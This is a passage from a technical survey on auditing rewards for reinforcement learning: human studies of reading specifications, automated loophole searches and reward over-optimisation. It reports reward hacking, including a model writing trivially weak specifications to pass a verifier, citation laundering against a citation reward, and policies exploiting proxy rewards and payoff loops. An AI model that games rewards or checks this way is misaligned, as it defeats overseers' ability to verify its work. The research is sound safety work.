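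Most participants were novices who had just learned the notation, and they lost only a small bonus if they approved a bad specification. Siu and colleagues don't treat 45% as an estimate of how professionals would do on a real robot. They add that formal-methods experts rarely check specifications by hand, and that experience in auditing or quality assurance might be more useful for this task.

The result still casts doubt on the field's frequent description of its specifications as interpretable. Siu and colleagues searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with terms such as "interpretable", and found 25 that claimed people could interpret the specifications. Twenty-two cited no social science to support the claim, and the other three cited some but did not use it in their methods. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own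 researchers.

### Making people show an example

In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make readers think harder. Fifty-five people each judged ten specifications in a simpler game, where the agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. This time they could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

Some participants had to draw three plans that met the specification and won before they could answer "valid", or one that met it and lost before they could answer "invalid". Some of these participants also got immediate feedback from software that checked whether each plan met the specification. A control group answered without having to draw any plans.

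| Group | Accuracy | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 |
| Examples, no feedback | 66% | 36 |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, even though drawing examples roughly doubled the time people spent. Overall accuracy was 65%, against 50% for guessing. This is hard to compare with the earlier 45%, because the number of options fell from three to two. As a rough estimate, if people know some of the answers and guess evenly on the rest, a score of 45% with three options means they knew about 18% of the answers, and 65% with two means they knew 30%. People do not really guess evenly, but both scores are low by this estimate.

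Three examples are weak evidence that a specification is valid. If 10% of the plans that meet it lose the game, three plans drawn at random from those that meet it will still all win 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. The participants weren't even drawing at random, since they needed winning plans to support the answer "valid".

The drawings also showed that some people gave right answers for wrong reasons. Among people who got no feedback, 34% of the plans did not meet the specification. When the specification was invalid, wrong answers came with plans that met it more often than right answers did. Apparently some people correctly rejected a specification because they thought it allowed a losing plan that it actually ruled out.

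Unlike in the earlier experiment, participants in this one did not do significantly better on valid specifications, so the bias towards approval needs more testing. One participant described a good way to counter this bias. They imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then checked whether it could also fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding edge cases, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, and having software show readers a range of plans that only just satisfy the specification.

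### Misread operators

Both experiments measured whether people reached the right verdict, but not which part of a formula they had misunderstood. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied such misunderstandings in LTL, the temporal logic whose symbols are either true or false. Their project began when two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither he nor an audience that knew something about the subject noticed.

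The team collected questions and wrong answers from 90 students, then used the most revealing questions to test 57 other students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and finally 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The questions concerned coloured lights or the parts of a locomotive. Some of the most common misreadings look like this when applied to the coffee robot, where → means "if … then":

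| Formula | What it means | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| ¬*plant* U *office* | The robot reaches the office and hits no plant before then. | A robot that never reaches the office is also fine, as long as it hits no plant. |
| *carrying* U *office* | The robot carries the coffee until it reaches the office, and may keep carrying it. | The robot must put the coffee down when it arrives. |
| *coffee* → X *office* | If the robot gets coffee at the first step, it is in the office at the second. | Whenever the robot gets coffee, it is in the office one step later. |
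| F(*office* ∧ X G ¬*office*) | The robot visits the office at least once and eventually stops visiting it. | The robot is in the office at exactly one step. |

About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who spoke aloud forgot that "until" requires the second event to happen. Two formal-methods researchers and 15 students made the mistake about "exactly one" when writing formulas. An overseer with the same misconception would approve a reward that also accepts a robot that enters the office fifty times before it stops.

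People made fewer mistakes when they translated formulas into English than when they translated English into formulas:

| Group | Wrong when reading LTL | Wrong when writing LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, speaking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The designer writes the specification, and the more mistakes the designer makes, the more the overseer has to find. If reading errors were independent, a researcher who misreads 15% of short formulas would read ten in a row correctly only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). Participants had no software to check their answers and no context for the formulas. In a real project they would have both, although software can't help much if the designer and the overseer share a misconception.

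Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later repeated the exercise with new groups. One group, mainly attendees of a specialist symposium on temporal logic for AI, got 20% of their English descriptions and 34% of their formulas wrong, though some may have rushed because they had only 15 minutes during the event. Students who learned only from a textbook got 48% of descriptions and 66% of formulas wrong.

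This study also covered LTL for finite sequences, which suits training episodes that end. Some formulas have a different meaning for finite sequences than for infinite ones. For instance, G(*red* → X(¬*red* ∧ X *red*)) requires that whenever a red light is on, it goes off at the next step and comes on again at the step after that. In a finite sequence, each red light would need another one two steps later, so the formula holds only if the light is never on. Seven answers instead described a blinking light in a sequence of at least three steps. An overseer who correctly understands LTL for infinite sequences could make the same mistake if they do not know which version the training software uses.

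### Teaching LTL and working around it

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the same researchers later built to correct these misconceptions. The system rewrites a correct formula as someone with a particular misconception would, then offers the result as a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question. A learner who picks that answer gets an explanation of the misconception and more questions about it.

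Another approach spares people the formulas altogether. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, describe a procedure for checking formulas that a language model has written:

1. The language model turns an English request into several candidate formulas, and software adds variants that contain common misconceptions.
2. The software picks two candidates and finds a sequence of events that one accepts and the other rejects.
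3. A person says whether that sequence should count as a success, which counts against one of the two.
4. The process repeats until one candidate is left, or until none is left and the software reports a problem.

For the coffee task, the candidates might include F(*coffee* ∧ F *office*) and F *coffee* ∧ F *office*. The software could show a robot that visits the office, walks to the coffee machine and stays there. This trip satisfies only the second formula. Anyone who wants coffee can reject the trip without knowing what F means, and that rejection is evidence against that formula.

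In a user study, people with almost no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 such judgements when they started with three candidates, 10 with seven and 13 with nine. These figures show that the work is manageable, but they do not measure accuracy. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a related method for finite sequences, in which a person labels sequences and answers questions in ordinary language. The paper leaves a user study to future work.

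This kind of procedure replaces a hard question about all behaviours with a series of easy questions about single behaviours, but it can only settle differences between the candidates. If none of them mentions plants, no two of them will differ on plants, so the person will never get the chance to object to how plants are treated.

### Goals and tables of rewards

People did much better in an experiment with simpler notations. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two ways of telling a robot what to do. A goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the door". A reward table gives a number for each combination of a fact and an action, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The three tasks were a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. Each had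 six or seven facts and four or five actions, so a reward table had roughly 24 to 35 cells.

The main studies involved 30 people, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen read a goal or a reward table and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with reward tables. The other 15 watched a video and tried to write a goal or a reward table that would produce the behaviour. Only 18% of the goals and 47% of the reward tables were correct.

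The low scores for writing partly reflect how the researchers presented the task. Many people listed facts that were true only in the middle of the video, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end. Rani and colleagues ran the writing task again with five new people and videos that marked when a fact stopped being true, and 73% of the goals and 67% of the reward tables were correct. In another version, 15 people worked only on the suitcase task and gave points only for facts, and 67% were correct with either notation. Writing was still harder than choosing a video, but the gap was much smaller.

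The researchers expected goals to be easier to use correctly than rewards, but found no good evidence that they were. People did prefer goals, and in the main writing study they took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 seconds to write a reward table.

The tasks used by Rani and colleagues had no chance events, and the robot could not get stuck in a loop, so readers never had to work out whether many small rewards would add up to more than one large one. This helps explain the 91% result, given that people trained in reinforcement learning had trouble with four numbers in the experiment by Booth and colleagues. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and warn that they may not carry over to more complex tasks.

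### One matching video or every possible plan

Participants had three options in both experiments, so guessing can't explain the gap between 45% and over 90%. But the tasks were very different. Choosing a video requires comparing three given behaviours with the specification, knowing that exactly one fits. To validate a specification, a person has to consider every plan it allows, including plans nobody has drawn, and answer "invalid" if even one is bad.

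Suppose an overseer reads F *coffee* ∧ F *office* ∧ G ¬*plant* and sees three videos, in which the robot makes a proper delivery, knocks over a fern, or never moves. The overseer picks the proper delivery and scores full marks. A robot that visits the office before getting coffee can also satisfy the formula, but none of the videos show this, so the test doesn't measure whether the overseer would have thought of it.

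The later study by Greenman and colleagues supports this explanation, because the same people did several tasks in one notation. The symposium group made errors on 8% of questions about whether a given sequence satisfied a formula, but got 20% of their descriptions of formulas wrong. Two groups of students who had attended lectures on the logic misjudged 2 to 3% of the sequences and got 16% of the descriptions wrong. Describing a formula is closer to validation than checking one sequence is, because a description has to cover everything the formula allows.

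Other differences probably contributed. The capture-the-flag specifications were written in an unfamiliar logic full of time limits and coordinates, while the goals and reward tables used short English phrases. A clean test would give both tasks to the same people with the same specifications, but neither team did this.

An audit needs the harder skill, because a loophole is usually a behaviour that the designers did not picture. When a reward has many possible values, the overseer can ignore low-scoring behaviours, but first has to work out which ones those are. The accuracy of over 90% is more relevant to the smaller job of judging a suspicious behaviour that something else has found, which a person can probably do well.

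### A score to guide tuning

People may also do better if software shows them a score for how well a reward agrees with examples they trust. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested such a score with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who had to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. Eight weights imply 28 trade-offs between pairs of terms, and these trade-offs differ enormously in size in the usual version of this reward.

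The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a reward with an expert's choices between pairs of recorded attempts. For each pair, software checks whether the reward gives a higher return to the attempt that the expert preferred. Without ties, the score is

(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs.

If a reward agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs, its score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

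All 11 participants watched 15 pairs of clips and could see the return that their current weights gave to each attempt. Six of them also saw the coefficient, updated after every change to the weights. Agents trained on the final rewards from these six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported about 30% less mental workload, though they still revised their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others.

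A single summary number seemed to matter a surprising amount, given that both groups could have calculated it from the returns they already had. But the groups were tiny, and the standard errors of the two success rates were 18 and 20 percentage points. The reported p-value of about 0.04 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would roughly double it, putting it above the usual threshold of 0.05.

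The coefficient measures fidelity on the chosen recordings, much as held-out accuracy does for a reward model. The expert in this study was one of the researchers, who had reviewed 148 pairs from agents trained on different rewards to produce varied behaviour. An overseer using the coefficient for an audit would need to ask how the recordings were chosen and what they leave out.

### Missing comparisons with reward models

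Muslimani and colleagues then trained reward models with a version of the same coefficient, so their paper contains both hand-tuned and learned rewards for Lunar Lander, but the 11 practitioners never saw the learned ones. None of these studies asked the same overseers to find faults in both written specifications and reward models.

The human evidence therefore doesn't show whether symbolic specifications or learned reward models are easier to audit. The 45% in capture the flag shows that a written specification can be hard to validate, but there is no comparable figure for a reward model. Anthropic's auditing game doesn't provide one, because its teams investigated a trained policy with a range of tools, while the people judging capture the flag had only a map and a specification.

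A fair comparison would plant the same fault in both kinds of reward. For the coffee task, one group might get a formula with no clause about plants, and another a reward model trained on judgements that ignored plants. Both groups would need equal time and the usual tools for their kind of reward, and researchers would have to count false alarms as well as faults found. If people caught the fault in 45% of formulas and 20% of reward models, the formula would be the better choice despite the low detection rate. If they instead caught it in 70% of reward models, because they could feed in a clip of a falling fern and check the reward, the reward model would have the advantage.

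## Searching for loopholes by machine

The people who judged capture-the-flag specifications had to imagine plans that nobody had drawn. Software can search those plans systematically. Because a specification has a fixed meaning, the software can work out what a whole class of behaviours earns without trying each one. Hardware engineers have long checked circuit specifications this way, and several of their methods apply to rewards. A reward model also gives any input a definite score, but knowing one essay's score doesn't let an auditor guarantee anything about another's.

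### Formulas that are true for the wrong reason

The easiest check needs only the formula. Rozier and Vardi argue in *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking* that if every possible sequence satisfies a formula, or none does, the formula must contain an error. A reward of 1 for satisfying such a formula would give every policy the same return, so training could not use it to improve the policy.

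Errors like this can creep in when several people add requirements. One person asks for coffee in the office, F(*office* ∧ *carrying*). Another bans drinks there, G(*office* → ¬*carrying*). Each rule makes sense, but no robot can satisfy both. Software can detect the conflict with a model checker, a program that determines whether every sequence a model can produce satisfies a formula:

1. Build a model that can produce every possible sequence of the symbols.
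2. Ask the model checker whether all these sequences violate the formula.
3. If they do, the formula is contradictory. If not, the checker returns a sequence that satisfies it.

Running the same test on the formula's negation shows whether the formula is always true. Rozier and Vardi compared 30 ways of encoding the automaton that the checker builds from the formula and found that none was best in every case. Their tool therefore runs several in parallel and stops when the first one finishes.

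A formula can pass this test and still be too easy to satisfy. For example, G(*coffee* → F *office*) requires the robot to reach the office whenever it has picked up coffee, so a robot that never picks up coffee satisfies it. Engineers call such a pass vacuous, and they detect it by replacing part of the formula. Replacing F *office* with "false" reduces the formula to G ¬*coffee*. If the system still satisfies that, the part about the office made no difference.

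Vacuous passes are common in practice. Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. But Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice* (2015), note that engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem. They define a narrower kind, based on "if" conditions that never come true, which in their experience always indicates a real problem. Checking for it added very little to the running time.

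The 20% figure describes hardware at one company and is weak evidence of how often rewards have this fault. There is more reason to worry about rewards, because a vacuous pass in hardware is an accident, while training pushes a policy towards whatever satisfies the formula most easily. Staying away from the coffee machine is easier than making a delivery. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a language model that learned to write specifications for existing code. The reward depended on a verifier confirming that the code met the specification, and the model exploited this by writing specifications so weak that they passed trivially.

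Some vacuity checks need no model of the system. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* treats a specification as suspect if a simpler one means the same thing. For example, the last clause of F(*coffee* ∧ F *office*) ∧ F *coffee* adds nothing, so whoever wrote the specification may have meant something else. This check would not flag G(*coffee* → F *office*), which is vacuous only for robots that avoid coffee.

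According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checking is now a standard step in commercial model checkers, but nothing equivalent exists for the commands and test suites that usually determine whether an AI agent's work passes. A test command can report success when it finds no tests to run, and an agent rewarded on that result would then receive the reward whatever it did.

### Loops that keep paying

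A reward machine is a graph, so software can search it for loops that pay without end. Suppose the coffee robot starts with a full cup. The machine pays 5 for delivering it, which takes three steps and ends the attempt. To discourage half-empty deliveries, the designers have also added a payment of 1 whenever the robot refills an empty cup. Tipping the coffee out takes one step and refilling the cup takes another. With a discount factor of 0.95, the returns are

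deliver: 5 × 0.95² ≈ 4.5
refill forever: 0.95 + 0.95³ + 0.95⁵ + … = 0.95/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 9.7.

The best policy under this reward is to pour coffee away forever, and software can discover this without any training. A graph search identifies the groups of states that the robot can keep returning to. If the machine has no penalties, any reward inside such a group belongs to a loop that the robot can repeat to earn reward forever. If the machine also has penalties, a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the loops whose total reward is positive. The software then compares the value of each loop with the value of finishing the task.

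By the same arithmetic, one repair would be to raise the reward for delivery above 10.8, so that it beats refilling. Lowering the discount factor to 0.85 would also work, since delivery would then be worth 3.6 and refilling 3.1, but it would change every other trade-off between early and late rewards.

A better repair is to penalize undoing progress. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent on a simulated bicycle that earned reward for riding towards its goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs to shaping rewards that lack the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). For the cup, let Φ be 1 while it is full and 0 when it is empty or delivered. Emptying the cup then subtracts 1 from the reward, refilling it adds 0.95, and carrying it full subtracts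 0.05 per step. Refilling forever has a value of −1, and delivery has a value of 3.5. Both values are exactly 1 lower than they would be with no reward for refilling, so delivery remains the better choice.

A search of the machine alone can raise false alarms, because the robot may have no way to empty the cup. For some rewards, the search is useless. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a machine with one state can express any Markov reward. Every transition that gives a reward in that machine loops from the state back to itself, so the search flags all of them. The CoastRunners score is a reward of this kind.

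Some loops are intended, such as a robot's daily mail round, so someone has to decide which ones are faults. *ARM-FM* (2025), which uses language models to write reward machines, gives part of this job to another language model. It instructs this critic to look for positive rewards on transitions that signify progress and to make sure that reward sizes do not allow reward hacking. The first instruction encourages the kind of reward that creates loops. A graph search could check for loops more reliably than a critic that only reads the machine.

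### Combining the reward with a model of the environment

Model checking can determine which loops and shortcuts are possible. For the rule "1 when the coffee reaches the office", software needs to track the robot's position, whether it has coffee and whether it has hit a plant. With 165 positions, that makes 165 × 2 × 2 = 660 combinations. The software starts from the robot's initial position, follows every action, and records each new combination it reaches. If it reaches a delivery that earns reward with a plant already broken, it can print the route. If it runs out of new combinations first, it has proved that no route in the model earns reward after breaking a plant.

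A loophole matters most if it yields a higher return than the intended behaviour. Software can check this by calculating the highest return available from each combination and deriving the best policy. If an exact model is small enough for this calculation, the designers could use that policy and skip reinforcement learning. Checking is therefore more useful with a coarser model, such as one with ten rooms instead of 165 squares. If the coarse model includes every route in the real office, a proof that none of its routes is bad also holds for the real office. A bad route in the coarse model may be impossible in the real office, so someone has to replay it in a simulator.

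Most published work of this kind checks the trained policy, and examples of checking the reward before training are hard to find. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) combines a trained policy with a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. The model checker Storm then verifies the combination against a formula about probabilities. An auditor of the reward would instead search across all high-reward policies for the worst result any of them could produce.

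The number of combinations is a constant problem. If the model records which of twenty plants are still standing, the 660 combinations become 330 × 2²⁰, or about 346 million. Recording only whether any plant has fallen keeps the number at 660, but somebody has to check that the simplification is safe.

The auditor also has to specify what counts as bad. The search found the broken plant only because the model recorded whether the plant was broken. If nobody had thought of plants, the model would have had 330 combinations and the search would have reported no problem. Someone reading the rule would miss the problem through the same omission, and more computing power would not correct it.

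He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, avoid part of this difficulty by asking a person to judge behaviour in environments that their method selects. The method assumes that the designer's reward works in the environments the designer has tried, but may fail elsewhere. It tracks many candidates for the true reward that fit this evidence, then proposes the environment where the designer's next revision should rule out the most candidates. They tested it on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane, with a reward made of six weighted terms. The proposed environments tended to be edge cases for the current reward, and the car's behaviour in unseen environments improved more quickly. The designer didn't need to list forbidden behaviours in advance, but did need a simulator and had to keep revising the reward.

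### Changing one detail at a time

Programmers sometimes check a test suite by breaking the program on purpose. They change a plus sign to a minus, or delete a line, and run the tests again. If the altered program, called a mutant, still passes, either the change did not affect what the program does or the tests have a gap. When the reward for a coding task is a test suite, an auditor can check it the same way by creating mutants of a correct solution. Any faulty mutant that passes would earn full reward.

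Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, apply the idea to formal specifications. They use Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what the code should do and a verifier tries to prove that it does. One of their examples is a program that returns the elements two lists have in common. The specification requires everything returned to be in both lists, but doesn't require the program to return everything that is in both. With the step that collects the elements deleted, the program always returns an empty list, and the proof still succeeds.

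The team created 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. On average, a program's specification caught 82% of its mutants. One person then spent eight hours examining 284 mutants that the specifications had missed, drawn from 24 files. Of these, 77 pointed to five weak specifications, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and 50 remained unclear. More than half were therefore false alarms, which only a person could identify.

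In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues instead use software that makes the specification slightly stricter and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the program does something that the original specification does not require, and a person decides whether the gap matters. Software can discard changes that weaken a specification, since these could never cause the proof to fail. Across all their tests, 61 changes survived, and 13 of those were false alarms.

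This approach and two others together found ten bugs in the specifications of six real systems that their developers had already verified. One specification, in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, would have accepted an encryption method that returned a single zero byte for every message. Formal statements in mathematics have similar defects. The search can take a lot of computing time, because a single proof of the largest systems takes about an hour. Checking one set of 197 changes took 162 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers.

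Before training, there is no finished program to compare a reward machine with, so an auditor would need a model of the environment instead. The auditor could change each of the 16 cases in the coffee reward machine in turn and check whether any route in the model earns a different reward. Changing the cases where *coffee* and *office* are both true has no effect if no square holds both, and this is harmless. If removing the plant rule for a robot without coffee has no effect, the model has no plants that the robot can reach before it gets coffee, so nothing in the model tests that rule.

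Testing a specification on wrong answers can also show how permissive it is. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run a program on real inputs and replace its answers with false ones. Their example program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty, and one false answer is 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. A specification that requires a non-empty list and an answer at least as large as every element rejects only one of four false answers. A second specification, which drops the non-empty requirement and adds that the answer must be in the list, rejects three. The verifier accepts both specifications, so verification alone would not show this difference.

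### Auditing a reward for citations

Deliberately spoiled examples can also test a programmatic reward that is too complicated for a model checker. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) audits a reward for language models that search a collection of passages and answer questions with citations. The reward is a weighted sum of seven terms, including the quality of the answer, how well the sources support it, and the resources used in searching. The audit alters a recorded attempt in a way that should lower the reward, then recalculates the reward. The attack succeeds if the altered attempt scores at least as high as the original.

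The three main attacks all keep the answer. One deletes every search, another replaces a citation with a passage number that does not exist, and the third replaces it with a real passage that the model never retrieved, which Liu and colleagues call citation laundering. A reward that checked only the answer failed against all three every time. The full reward rejected every deleted search and every invented passage number, but laundering succeeded on 4.30% of questions when the attacker took the passage with the best word overlap, and on 6.66% when the attacker could pick the highest-scoring of up to eight candidates. With another way of ranking passages and 16 candidates, it succeeded on 13.74%.

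The reward already had a rule against laundering, but the rule was one of seven flags averaged into a term with a weight of 0.55, so breaking it lowered the reward by only 0.55/7, or about 0.08. Liu and colleagues added a separate penalty of 1.2. The largest recorded gain from laundering was 0.81, so no recorded attack could still increase the reward, and none of the attacks on 593 questions succeeded.

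Zero successes do not prove that the true rate is zero. If laundering worked on a share p of such questions, the chance of seeing no success in 593 would be (1 − p)⁵⁹³. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/593) ≈ 0.50%,

which is the upper bound that Liu and colleagues report with 95% confidence. The bound applies to similar questions and the same method of choosing passages. It does not cover a cleverer attacker, and training may well produce one.

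Adding further penalties made the reward worse. A stricter version, which also penalised citations outside the benchmark's list of supporting passages, let laundering succeed on 3.37% of questions. In one case, laundering gained 0.81 under the original reward, and the new penalty of 1.2 turned this into a loss of 0.39. Under the stricter version, laundering also removed a citation that carried a 0.8 penalty, so it gained 0.41. Someone reading the two versions would probably have judged the stricter one safer.

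The simpler repair also blocked every attack on recorded attempts from four language models. But during training, only 18 of 58,368 attempts triggered the new penalty, and the trained model laundered citations no less often than before.

### Attacking a reward model

An auditor can search a reward model for inputs that score higher than they should. With access to the weights, the auditor can compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input, then change the input in the direction that raises the score. This is straightforward for images, but words can't be changed by small amounts, so attacks on text either use gradients to suggest substitutions or work without gradients.

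In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack a reward model. The attacker earns a high reward for responses that the target model scores above the average for ordinary responses but a second reward model scores poorly. The second model stands in for human judges, who would be too slow to consult at every step.

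The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. The models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. In a controlled experiment where a large reward model served as the true reward, the attack worked on every test prompt, compared with 19% for an older method that replaces words with synonyms.

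The team also used these responses to repair the reward model. They added about 1,000 of them to the training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary response, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Policies could then train on the resulting reward model for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

That is a substantial improvement, but the failed attack shows only that this attacker found nothing more. The attacker looks for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it will tend to miss a fault that they share. For instance, many reward models score confident answers too highly, and if both models did so equally, the attacker would find no disagreement.

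A proof would have to cover every input. Software can sometimes produce such a proof for a small neural network. In a common design, each unit either outputs zero or passes its input on. Once the software fixes which units do which, the network becomes a linear formula that a solver can handle. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰, so the solver has to eliminate most of them in large groups. Katz and colleagues did this in 2017 for aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size. Later tools handle much larger networks, but mostly to prove that tiny changes to a given image cannot alter the output. A reward model for text has billions of weights and more complicated units.

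Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor would still have to state precisely what to prove. "Adding a blank line never changes the score by more than 0.1" is precise enough for a solver, but "No manipulative essay scores above 5" would first require someone to define manipulation in a formal language.

### When a search finds nothing

A successful search gives the auditor something concrete to examine, whether the reward is written or learned. The searches differ more in what an auditor may conclude when they find nothing:

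| Search | A successful search finds | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability and vacuity | a contradiction, or a clause that has no effect | the formula is free of that fault, but may still express the wrong task |
| Loops and model checking | a route to replay in a simulator | no such route exists in the model |
| Mutation | a change that makes no difference | the specification catches the changes tried |
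| Edited attempts | a worse attempt with an equal or higher score | a bound on the failure rate for the same edits and similar cases |
| Trained attacker | a bad response with a high score | that attacker failed |

Only model checking can rule out a loophole for every policy at once, but its guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. If the model counts a plant as broken only when the robot collides with it, the proof does not cover a robot that parks against the radiator and lets the ferns dry out.

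## What happens when a policy is trained against each kind

Training is also a search for loopholes, and it tries far more behaviours than an auditor can. Even a small run described below called its verifier about 200,000 times. Training makes high-scoring behaviours more common, so answers that exploit a reward mistake can be too rare to affect an audit's test set, yet make up most of a policy's answers by the end. Researchers have trained policies against learned rewards, coded rewards and mixtures of the two while also tracking a more trustworthy score.

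### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before the results get worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to choose between pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

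They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases, the team measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of 1,000 answers has a KL divergence of about 5.9. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score rose and fell as follows:

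best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to the best of about 150 answers, and the gain falls to zero at d = 4. Halving β moves the peak to d = 4 and doubles its height. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, also held in a test up to n = 60,000.

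The proxy score kept climbing after the gold score had started to fall, so an overseer who watched only the training reward would have seen steady progress. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. When the policy was five times larger, its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from its starting point. Penalizing the KL divergence only had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

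The gold model was a neural network of the same family as the proxies, so they may have shared errors that the experiment could not detect. The curves also leave out any difference between what people choose and what they want.

### How far the training data can take a policy

Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A developer who drops the reward model therefore still faces over-optimisation, and an auditor no longer has a separate reward model to test.

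Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified setting in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that training may use, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Then

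gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Two separate limits produce this formula. The first is that moving a policy by K can raise the average of a bell curve by at most σ√(2K). The second comes from the data, since M comparisons include at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and give no information about any others. The best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so no method can gain more than roughly that from the comparisons, with N about 2pM.

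Once K passes log(pM), there is no more information to guide optimisation, so extra optimisation can only exploit the proxy's errors. The useful amount of optimisation grows very slowly with data, since doubling the number of comparisons raises log(pM) by log 2, or about 0.69, whatever p is.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain from each proxy followed √log M closely (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy). Plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (0.990), but √log M fitted the larger proxies better. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, not reinforcement learning, so the rule still needs to be tested on trained policies. If it holds there, an auditor should ask how many comparisons went into a reward model and how far training will move the policy, neither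 of which can be read from the reward model's accuracy.

### Two kinds of answer checker

The closest direct comparison between coded and learned rewards comes from mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares verifiers that decide whether a model's final answer matches a reference answer. Rule-based verifiers use handwritten code, and model-based verifiers use a language model.

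The team first tested the verifiers on a fixed set of 8,000 answers from four collections of problems. GPT-4o labeled each answer right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Three widely used rule-based verifiers had precision above 99%, meaning that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right. Their recall, the share of right answers they accepted, averaged only 86%. They typically rejected right answers because of an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" when the reference answer was "3 hours".

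Recall was lower for answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms. A rule-based verifier that was adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for its successor, even if the verifier's code hasn't changed. Recall also fell below 60% on a collection of general science questions.

To recover correct answers that the rules wrongly reject, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier in which a small language model rechecks only the rejected answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with each verifier. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 with the rules alone and 57.3 with the hybrid. Training for longer did not close the gap, so the wrong rejections did hurt the model's performance.

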